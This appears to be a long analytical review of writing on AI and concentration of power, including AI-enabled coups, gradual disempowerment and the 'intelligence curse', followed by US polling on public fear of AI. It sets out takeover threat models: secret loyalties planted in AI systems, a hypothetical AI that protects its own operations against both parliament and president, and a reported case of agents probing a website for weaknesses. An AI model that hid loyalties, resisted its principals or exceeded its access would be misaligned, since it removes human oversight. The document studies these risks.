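Nielsen thinks sceptics would do better to argue that people could control AI as they control other powerful actors, through laws, institutions, norms and education. He answers that this works only if those controls keep pace with the systems. That condition is fair, but it makes the disagreement depend again on how quickly AI will improve and spread.

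### Owners who need nobody's cooperation

Anyone who wants to rule a country by force has always needed many others to cooperate. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops occupied Berlin, but officials would not carry out his orders and workers went on a general strike. Kapp gave up within five days. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

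Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI that could replace soldiers, officials and workers would remove this protection. They describe three ways to seize power with it. A head of state could openly replace people with AI systems that obey no one else. A small group could keep the strongest systems to itself and use them to plan, break into computers and design weapons. Or somebody could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people then install. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage in which they compare such a system to a spy, who pretends to serve the law and the public while working for somebody else. Developers can make a whole workforce by copying a few systems, so tampering with those few would be enough to compromise all of it. They think the leaders of AI projects are the greatest risk.

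An automated army would also be an unusually attractive target for a foreign enemy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a successful cyberattack could give the attacker control of the army, whereas most attacks can only destroy one.

The same work describes how a small group could pull ahead without using force. Suppose two countries follow exactly the same path of growth, one of them a year behind the other. If their economies double every year, the leader will always be twice as rich. But suppose that growth itself speeds up, so that an economy doubles in the first year, grows fourfold in the second and sixteenfold in the third:

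- After one year the leader has grown from 1 to 2, and the follower is at 1.
- After two years the leader is at 8 and the follower at 2.
- After three years the leader is at 128 and the follower at 8.

The leader is then 16 times as rich, even though the follower has made no mistakes and is still only a year behind. No one knows whether growth would speed up like this, and nothing close to it has ever happened.

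The main reason to doubt that a coup would succeed is that plotters would have rivals. Other companies and governments would have AI too, and their experts could look for secret loyalties or help defend the constitution. This protection depends on the rivals staying close behind and having access to the systems they need to check. It also does little against a president who automates the army openly and legally, for ordinary reasons such as cost or fear of a foreign enemy, and misuses it years later.

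Plotters would also have to trust their AI systems. A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* on the website LessWrong thought that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power. The plotter would have removed the people who might have kept the AI in check, and could then lose power to it.

### Losing influence without a seizure

People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work for money, and customers have money because they also do useful work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how much of the economy consists of people producing things for other people. Workers have received about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

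They argue that this mutual need protects people at least as much as votes do. Governments need taxes, soldiers and officials, so they have reasons to educate people and avoid provoking them. Even a dictator needs police officers who will turn up for work. If AI did all this work, people would keep their votes, but governments and companies would have much less to lose by ignoring them. Each decision to automate could make sense for whoever made it, because companies that kept people in charge would lose business to faster rivals and governments would fear falling behind other countries.

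People might still live well on benefits or investments while directing a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In a harsher version, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they struggled to afford necessities.

Culture could change in a similar way. Until now, a harmful ideology has needed enough living followers to keep it going, which has limited the damage it could do. AI systems that could write, spread and respond to ideas by themselves would remove that limit.

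A person could also lose influence over their own decisions. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI that can only affect the world when a person acts on its advice. The fraction of the person's behaviour that comes from the advice is called ε, and following advice today raises ε tomorrow. Suppose somebody starts by following AI advice on a tenth of their decisions, and each week hands over a tenth of the decisions they still make alone. After *n* weeks, ε = 1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹, which reaches about 89% after 20 weeks, even though no single week felt like a loss. The model assumes that influence grows with use, but real people sometimes stop listening to an adviser, especially after bad advice.

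Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a similar complaint about gradual disempowerment as a whole. His *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) says the theory includes only the feedback that makes matters worse. The theory describes a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, although people have often fought over new technology and changed its course. Jedlička expects protest, counter-protest and countries moving at different speeds, any of which could halt or reverse the slide. Public fear of AI would presumably help to slow it. He doesn't find this especially reassuring, because he thinks the conflicts that people start in expectation of advanced AI could do as much damage as the AI itself.

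Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They expect companies that profit from automation to spend some of that money influencing laws and public opinion. Limits on AI would also cost money, so the temptation to get round them would grow, and countries that kept to them might fall behind.

Jedlička is probably right that a smooth decline is unlikely. But a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so resistance has to come early, when the harm is still hard to see. If it comes too late, people may be unable to regain their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and no realistic way of ever regaining it remains, so a long period of weak democracy would not qualify.

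### A country that no longer needs taxpayers

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing their citizens' work, most of them by selling oil. Political scientists call these rentier states. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could put every government in this position. Its title refers to the resource curse, the pattern in which many countries rich in oil or minerals have grown more slowly and treated their people worse than countries with more varied economies. If AI were the resource, the governments and companies that earned their money from it would have no financial reason to invest in people.

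Suppose a democracy gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages and shopping, and AI replaces nearly all its workers over fifteen years. The government then gets three-quarters of its revenue from a few AI companies, about the share that Saudi Arabia gets from oil. It pays every adult a monthly allowance, and AI systems run the police, the army and the tax office.

Gradual disempowerment would require no further event once machines did most of the work. Elections would go on, and people might be richer than their parents. But a general strike would stop nothing, and the treasury would lose no money if the schools got worse. Citizens would receive money from the government instead of funding it with their taxes. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, economic leverage would have shifted from the people to the state.

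Now suppose the president loses an election and attempts an AI-enabled coup by ordering the police to close parliament. In 1920 the officials and workers of Berlin could refuse to cooperate with Kapp, but this country has already replaced the people who might have refused. The president can also stop the allowance of anyone who protests, at no cost to the treasury.

In a takeover, the police systems would ignore the president as well. Perhaps the AI that runs them learned in training to protect its own operations and treats both parliament and the president as threats. The president calls the army, but the same AI runs it, so the president now has no more power than anyone else.

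An inspector who visited the year before might not have been able to tell which of these three outcomes would follow. In each case, the country had already lost most of its protection when it replaced the people who could refuse.

Real rentier states suggest that money does not determine how well people fare. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats of revolt, which gave some rulers, including Oman's, a reason to build a welfare state.

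Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved over $300,000 a person in a national fund. It was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. Drago and Laine warn that few countries can copy this, and they cite research that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil. But the same research found that countries that were already fairly democratic avoided this harm, which is more encouraging for established democracies than Drago and Laine suggest. Political scientists also dispute how much of the harm comes from oil itself, since badly governed countries may depend on oil because they failed to develop anything else.

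The best reply is that AI would differ from oil in the ways that matter most here. Oil states still need people to staff their armies and offices, and their oil will run out, which gives them a reason to develop other industries. AI could replace the staff and would not run out. Cheap armed drones and constant surveillance could also make revolt hopeless, and the threat of revolt seems to be what helped the Omanis.

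Drago and Laine also offer a much older precedent. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite with chariots could have bronze weapons, and power became concentrated in its hands. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power and wealth then spread more widely. AI weapons might likewise concentrate power if only a few could afford them, or spread it if many could.

### Nielsen's argument about raw power

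Nielsen is less concerned with who would hold the power than with how much power there would be. He thinks public discussion has focused too much on machines that escape control. People are used to controlling technology, so they find such stories hard to believe and dismiss the whole danger. He thinks they are wrong to dismiss it, because even a superintelligence that always obeyed would give enormous power to whoever directed it.

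Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists, and police found enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed only dozens, partly because the group made and released its weapons badly. Nielsen fears that AI would supply the missing skill. Safeguards in a chatbot might not help for long, since the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining a freely available model to give much more help with pandemic viruses.

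This draws on Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some cheap and simple technology may be capable of destroying civilisation, though nobody knows of one. Nielsen argues that a machine built to understand nature deeply would probably find such a technology if it exists, because useful and dangerous discoveries come from the same knowledge. Quantum mechanics, for instance, contributed to modern medicine and electronics and also to nuclear weapons.

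This argument covers mass killing as well as rule over people. A cultist with a virus could kill millions without being able to govern anyone. The same reasoning applies to the president with the automated police, because neither needs a rogue machine. Anyone who rejects AI takeover as science fiction still has to explain why nobody would misuse an obedient superintelligence, or why others could stop them.

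The objection Nielsen takes most seriously is that societies deal with dangers as they appear. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and institutions have overcome the early problems of thousands of other inventions. He replies that such responses take time and that a sudden advance can surprise even experts. Admiral William Leahy, a senior military adviser who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's mistake doesn't show that a cheap way to destroy civilisation exists, and Nielsen accepts that his concern rests partly on simplified models and judgement.

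### Remedies that work against each other

If rogue AI is the main danger, it makes sense to have few projects under tight control. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a proposal to merge the leading Western efforts into a single government-backed project. Western companies would no longer race one another, so they would have less reason to neglect safety, and one site might be easier to guard against theft. But China might speed up in response, and spies would have a more valuable target.

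The project would also be very useful to someone trying to seize power, because it would have no Western competitors, it would work closely with the president, and fewer outside experts could discover a secret loyalty in its systems. Its founders could write limits on its power into law, but a project that powerful might later ignore them. Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses that it is very unsure.

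Drago and Laine go further and say that locking down and centralising AI is the most likely trigger of the intelligence curse. They criticise the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a global body to decide who may train AI models, except quite small ones. PauseAI itself concedes that centralisation could make a takeover more likely. They also criticise Bostrom's thought experiment in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones so that the authorities can stop anyone building a catastrophic weapon. Drago and Laine would rather spread AI widely, in forms that help people work instead of replacing them, so that governments and companies still need people.

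Spreading AI would make a coup harder, but it would also give more people dangerous abilities. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) accepts that freely available models might distribute power more fairly for a while. But he thinks that in the long run humans would have too much power available to them, and that sharing it more widely would make this worse. He also recognises that keeping every system safe forever seems to require surveillance of everybody, which he calls "a fraught path".

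Alignment research involves a similar conflict, because it makes an AI takeover less likely but could also give someone planning a coup the reliably obedient AI they need. Nielsen adds that alignment speeds up AI development by making AI more useful and profitable. He compares it to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb explodes, since nobody would build bombs that went off at random. But people might still build an unreliable superintelligence if they thought they could manage it, so leaving alignment unsolved would be a poor way to prevent coups.

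Some measures avoid most of these conflicts. Drago and Laine want companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, and cities to test sewage for new diseases. Both would make a pandemic less likely whether a cultist or a machine was behind it, and neither requires one authority to own all the AI. Davidson and colleagues want independent experts to examine AI systems for secret loyalties, which could also uncover goals that nobody intended. But the experts would need deep access to the companies' most valuable systems, which would increase the number of people who could steal them.

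## How many people fear superintelligence, and does it affect how they vote?

Most Americans tell pollsters that advanced AI could be a grave danger, but hardly any name it as a reason for their vote. The share who express worry depends heavily on how the question is worded, and few polls ask about superintelligence itself. Nearly all of these polls were conducted in the United States.

### How worried Americans say they are

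On 13–15 September 2026 the London firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for the news organisation Politico, asking how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% said this was "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it "moderate". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

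News reports combined the first three groups and wrote that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. The exact sum is 63%, or 37% without the "moderate" group. A moderate risk of human extinction might mean a 5% chance to one person and a 40% chance to another. Landymore's "terrified" also goes further than the poll, which measured people's beliefs about the risk, not their feelings.

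The fear is not very partisan. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters, and the two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain". They differed more about whether developers should pause. Overall, 48% thought AI was already "good enough" and wanted a pause, while 31% wanted developers to continue because of the benefits. Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%, but Trump voters only by 44% to 40%.

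Two days after Politico's results appeared, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This question measures fear of losing control more directly than Politico's does, because people misusing AI could also "destroy humanity". But the question didn't specify how serious the harm would be, so a respondent could have been thinking of a self-driving car that hits a cyclist.

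The poll with the soundest sample is probably the one that the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran on 24–28 September. They interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC recruits by random selection, whereas many online polls rely on volunteers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Three-quarters of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too quickly".

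About 8 in 10 also said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About as many wanted the government to protect workers. People can want the government to keep AI under human control without thinking that humans are likely to lose it, so this result is weaker evidence of fear than it may seem. The same caution applies to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June, in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

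Those questions were about AI in general or "advanced" AI. At the end of September, Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence by name. It defined the term for them as AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", and gave science, strategy and persuasion as examples. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought that humans would keep little or no control over it if somebody did.

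The 61% figure is the most direct measure here of the fear that superintelligence would overpower people. The definition was useful because the federal government adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI that same week. But the definition may also have influenced the answers, since telling respondents that a machine would beat humans at strategy and persuasion gives them much of the argument for expecting it to escape control.

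A year earlier, between 29 September and 5 October 2025, the same firm had surveyed 2,000 adults. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports that just under two-thirds supported a pause until developers could prove that the technology was safe. The two surveys asked different questions of different groups, so they cannot show whether opposition rose or fell.

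### Is AI scarier than a death in the family?

In an October 2026 ranking of what frightens Americans, AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI harming the economy came seventh (Tangermann, 2026, *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*). Tangermann concluded that people fear AI more than a terminal diagnosis for someone they love.

The ranking comes from the Survey of American Fears, which Chapman University in California runs every year, and it does not support that conclusion because of how it is compiled. *What are Americans really afraid of?* (Chapman University, 2025) explains that researchers ask a national sample about more than 90 fears, one at a time, and rank each by the share who say they are "afraid" or "very afraid". They don't ask anyone whether they fear AI more than a parent's death. A woman who is uneasy about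 AI in elections and terrified about her mother's scan can count equally toward both totals.

Small differences in percentage also move a fear a long way up or down the list. *The Chapman Survey of American Fears* (Chapman University, 2025) gives the previous year's full results, in which 58.2% of respondents had the third-ranked fear and 52.7% had the tenth. A rise of six percentage points would have moved the tenth fear up to third. AI replacing workers ranked 17th that year, with just under half of respondents afraid of it.

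The two AI fears in the 2026 top ten are about AI's effects on politics and the economy, not about machines taking control. People could use AI to damage either one, for example by making fake campaign videos. Ashley Wendell Kranjac, one of the Chapman sociologists, warned that the top ten gives an incomplete picture because many other fears had fallen.

### What people had been hearing

The September polls followed a couple of weeks of alarming news about AI. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September. In the same week a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". By 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had published an essay calling on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing AI down. By then, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed the idea. Public First began its interviews on 13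 September. About half of its respondents thought that AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

AI misbehavior was also in the news on the day Politico released its results. The Express Tribune reported that "rogue agents" from OpenAI had looked for weaknesses in Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, two months before a major hack.

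These events may have raised the September figures, but people were already worried. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), an August survey, half of Americans said they were worried about AI. Three in ten said they were angry about it, up from 19% in late 2024. Among people who used AI every day, 48% were worried. To isolate the effect of September's news, a pollster would have had to ask similar samples the same question just before and after it.

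### How the question changes the answer

Two polls from 2026 asked whether AI does more harm than good, and one got a majority while the other did not:

- In a poll by Quinnipiac University, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives.
- In a poll by Gallup, 39% said AI does more harm than good to society.

Gallup (2026) offered a third answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose it. Many people who lean slightly towards "harm" will probably choose a middle answer if offered one. The results also differ because Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about people's own lives, while Gallup asked about society. A newspaper could still have reported either that most Americans think AI is harmful or that most do not, depending on which poll it used.

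Changes in a poll's results over time are safer to rely on than any single result, provided that the pollster keeps the question the same. Gallup's 39% was up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as in 2023. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) notes that Quinnipiac's 55% was up 11 points from the previous April. Both increases came before September's warnings.

The alternative offered can matter as much as the middle option. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked voters whether they would ban a local data centre, one of the large buildings full of computers that AI runs on. 57% chose the ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38% did when the alternative included mandatory safeguards. The institute favours mandatory standards, so the second result suits its case, but the 19-point drop is still a good example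 of how much the alternative can change people's answers.

Poll results on extinction show the same sensitivity. The American magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of a similar outcome, or 37% if "moderate" answers are excluded. Some of the gap may be due to the summer's news, or to the difference between voters and all adults, but most of it could be because "likely" is a stricter standard than "at least a moderate risk". Together, the polls suggest that between a quarter and two-fifths of Americans think AI will probably, or quite possibly, end humanity, and that another large group will not rule it out.

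### Outside the United States

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report an experiment from December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They showed each person pairs of made-up proposals for regulating AI and asked which was better. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This random variation let the researchers work out how much each feature added to a proposal's appeal.

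Across the seven countries, a proposal that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one that put innovation first, or roughly 56% against 44%. That gap was about four times as large as the gap for either of the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and weaker in India. In China, proposals that put safety first also did better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

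Chinese respondents were nevertheless among the most supportive of regulating AI in general. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may give more weight to technology-driven growth, which would explain why they want rules but do not insist that safety come first. Some Chinese respondents may also have been cautious in answering a survey about government policy.

The experiment covered AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. A German who wants safety rules for police software may never have thought about superintelligence, so the result doesn't measure how many Germans fear it. But the result makes it less likely that wariness about AI is peculiar to Americans.

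### Few people put AI first

AI had low salience in The Argument's poll, meaning that voters gave it little weight relative to other issues. Only 6% put AI among their two most important issues, although 27% thought it likely to cause extinction. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

Those three figures allow a further calculation:

- 27% − 25% = 2% of voters thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two.
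- 2 ÷ 27 = about 7% of the people who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two.

Voters who expected AI to end humanity were therefore barely more likely to make it a priority than voters in general. Because of rounding, the true figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%, but even 11% would be remarkably low. Most voters who made AI a priority probably had another reason, such as jobs.

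Other surveys from 2026 also put AI well down the list. In one reported by Gizmodo, it ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other over the past year and had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion. Five days before the midterm elections, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that voters were most concerned about the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

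### The November midterms

The Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Mousicos had suggested before the vote that fear of superintelligence might affect the result, but later evidence gives little sign that it did. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said at an event that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Similarly, *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports that in a poll of 3,000 midterm voters by the progressive group Navigator Research, the cost of living was the strongest motive, and healthcare, corruption, immigration and the war also played a part.

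The exit polls seem to contradict this. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. The questions probably differed again. A voter can call data centres, food prices and the war all major factors but can give only one main reason for a vote, so data centres can be a major factor for over half of voters and the main reason for almost none.

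When people voted directly on data centres, the side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or objected to data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for data centres and other projects.

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, goes further and argues that anger over data centres helped the Democrats to win key races, while well-funded groups that favour faster AI development got few victories for their money. One of those groups, Leading the Future, started with about $100 million. Most people who opposed data centres voted Democratic, but most Republicans also opposed having a new one nearby and still voted Republican. The Democrats also had the advantage on the cost of living, so it is hard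 to say how many seats they won because of data centres.

People who opposed data centres complained about electricity bills, water and the local environment, so their votes do not show opposition to superintelligence. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether companies would use them for surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, thought that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings, but did not think the complaints irrational. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard from voters a vaguer worry that the world was moving faster and "less and less in their control".

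### Why doesn't the fear decide votes?

The simplest explanation is that other issues crowd AI out, which partly accounts for its share of only 6%. People have bills to pay now, and the question allows only two answers. But this does not explain why people who expect extinction are hardly more likely than others to choose AI, since extinction ought to matter to them at least as much as food prices.

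Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will remain theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls had long shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt the Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. Voters surveyed by The Argument opposed banning automation in most industries but supported a ban in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers have already had the most contact with AI. Lundgren and Tallberg similarly found that people who expected AI to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety.

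If voters rank AI low because a catastrophe seems far off, people who expect one within ten years should rank it much higher than people who expect one in a century. A pollster could check this by asking people when they expect a catastrophe and comparing how they rank AI. A serious accident that harmed ordinary people should also raise AI's ranking quickly. The September warnings are not a proper test of this, because most voters had still only been warned of harm.

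Another possibility is that people feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the *Terminator* films, in which robots turn on people, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Many others may feel the same. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 57% of Americans said the world was moving too fast for them to keep up.

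The parties give such voters little to choose between. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Somebody who thinks neither party would stop superintelligence has no reason to base their vote on it, however frightened they are. The data centre votes fit this explanation well, because people could reject a data centre directly, and did. They also fit the first two explanations, since a data centre is close to home and affects people's bills. An experiment could distinguish between the three explanations by telling a randomly chosen half of a sample about a candidate with a realistic plan to stop superintelligence, then measuring whether AI becomes more important to that half.

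The last explanation is that many of the answers are shallow. Telling a pollster that humanity will probably go extinct has no consequences, and somebody who has never considered the question may choose whichever answer sounds sensible. The large effects of wording support this explanation. However, the Institute for Family Studies (2026), an American research group, found that many people's dislike of AI was too strong for multiple-choice answers to capture. In its survey, 36% of voters called AI "a big threat" and another 35% called it "concerning". But people can strongly dislike AI for other reasons, such as its effect on their children's homework, so their dislike does not show that they have a settled belief about extinction.

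Interviewing the same people again a few months later would be a better test. If many of the 27% changed their answer without any important news in between, their belief was never very firm. If they gave the same answer and still left AI out of their top two, shallow answers would no longer be a good explanation, and distance and helplessness would be more likely.

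## Is power over people what the public fears most?

The answer depends on the options pollsters offer. Americans shown a list of arguments against superintelligence rate the loss of control as highly as extinction. Those shown a general list of AI's possible harms worry more about jobs and misinformation. When made to choose between the two, more Americans fear people who use AI to do harm than fear AI that acts by itself.

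### When every danger comes from superhuman AI

In the survey of 2,000 US adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, Bryson Gillette asked respondents to rate six reasons not to develop superhuman AI. The table shows the share who called each reason "somewhat" or "very" good, overall and among people who did well or badly on a test of their knowledge of what AI can already do.

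| Reason not to develop superhuman AI | Everyone | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity could go extinct | 66% | 79% | 48% |
| AI could become impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 52% |
| AI could replace human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 49% |
| Power could concentrate in whoever creates it | 65% | 75% | 48% |
| AI could improve itself beyond human intervention | 64% | 75% | 52% |
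| AI could transform human society and values | 61% | 66% | 50% |

Control, decision-making, concentrated power and self-improvement all concern who is in charge, and people rated them about as highly as extinction. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents "replacement" and "extinction" as the top reasons, but the top five are within two points of each other, less than the 2.2-point margin of error, which is too close together to single any out.

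The scores are similar partly because people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about the others too. Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* describes a study from October 2025 in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns. The average correlation between pairs of concerns was 0.48, and a single factor, roughly how worried a person is about AI in general, accounted for about half of the variation in answers. Some respondents may also call any plausible reason a good one. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 67% thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, almost exactly the share who thought extinction was a good reason not to.

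The introduction to the questions may also have raised the scores. Before answering, respondents read that superhuman AI could "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations", for example in a military campaign, and could design even better AI. They also read that many researchers expect superhuman AI to follow quickly, perhaps within weeks, once AI matches human experts. The text mentioned "enormous benefits" too, but like the definition in the firm's 2026 poll, it gave people reasons to expect a loss of control.

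In an experiment in Travis M.'s study, about half of the participants saw a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the rest also saw a longer description with examples. Average concern was only 0.14 points higher in the second group on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So a few extra frightening details probably make little difference. However, even the short definition of superintelligence described an AI that "gains the power to shape civilization", so the experiment can't show how people would have answered if the definition hadn't mentioned power.

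The 31-point gap between high and low scorers on extinction also needs some caution, because part of it probably comes from suspicion of AI rather than knowledge of it. High scorers got at least 12 of the test's 16 questions right. Bryson Gillette seems to have marked it correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Fewer than half of respondents answered the deception question correctly, and fewer still the shutdown question. Those answers may well be correct, but somebody who already distrusts AI is also more likely to guess them, so the test measures suspicion as well as knowledge.

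The pattern is different when people rate their own knowledge. Among those who called their knowledge of AI advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of low scorers. Travis M. found no relationship between how much people said they knew and how worried they were. The table therefore does not show that learning about AI makes people afraid of it.

Bryson Gillette also asked about "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled people without greatly exceeding them. This time the list of reasons included mass unemployment, which got 61%, compared with 63% for a massive concentration of wealth and power and 64% for systems that pursue their goals in harmful ways. The list of reasons against superhuman AI did not include unemployment, so the survey cannot show whether it would have outscored losing control.

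### When jobs and scams are on the list

A month later, a much larger survey produced a different ranking. Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025, for the first round of its series, the Anthropic Public Record. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were about each on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried".

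Job loss worried the most people (64%), followed by cognitive dependency, meaning that people become unable to think for themselves (56%), and misinformation (52%). More people worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". Only the top three harms worried a majority, and every harm worried at least a quarter, so the figure for "going rogue" must be between 25% and 50%.

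That is at least 16 points below the 66% who told Bryson Gillette that losing control was a good reason not to build superhuman AI. Public opinion can't have changed that much in a few weeks, so most of the gap must come from differences between the questions. Someone can think the risk of an explosion is a good reason not to build a chemical works beside a school without worrying about it. Anthropic's respondents were also rating the harms of AI in general, which many people know mainly as a chatbot, rather than those of a system that could outmanoeuvre an army.

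The word "personally" may also have affected the answers. In Travis M.'s study, 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. While 43% were more worried for society than for themselves, hardly anyone was more worried for themselves. A respondent who took "personally" to mean "in my own life" would be more likely to mark job loss than the loss of civilisation.

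In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,132 US citizens on 5–7 March 2025, 74% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would concentrate power in technology companies. This concern ranked only 11th among 15 possible effects, although the Future of Life Institute cites it as evidence that people fear being overpowered. Misleading "deepfake" video and audio ranked first with 85%, and 77% were concerned about the replacement of human jobs.

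Other items on YouGov's list also involve power over people, so it is fairer to group them:

- The manipulation of human behaviour (80%), a decline of human oversight (79%), more powerful surveillance states (76%) and the concentration of power in technology companies (74%) average about 77%.
- The other eleven effects, from deepfakes to worse mental health, average about 75%.

The grouping is a matter of judgement, but moving the erosion of privacy (83%) to the first group only widens the gap from two points to four. People in this poll worried about power roughly as much as about everything else. In a separate question, only 37% were concerned about the end of the human race.

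Travis M.'s ranking suggests that people care a great deal about who has power. Misinformation came first, scams and manipulation second, and AI in the hands of authoritarian governments third. Job loss was fourth and the concentration of power fifth. Gradually handing control to AI came seventh, and superintelligence only 13th of 16. With 403 participants, neighbouring items could easily be in the wrong order, but the top three were clearly ahead of the bottom 12. Americans in this sample were more afraid of an authoritarian government with AI than of a superintelligence, although on average they were more than "somewhat concerned" about both.

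Jobs and control sometimes rank equally as public concerns, as they did when the AP-NORC poll asked what the government should make a priority. Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both issues. However, respondents did not have to choose between jobs and control.

### What people say without a list

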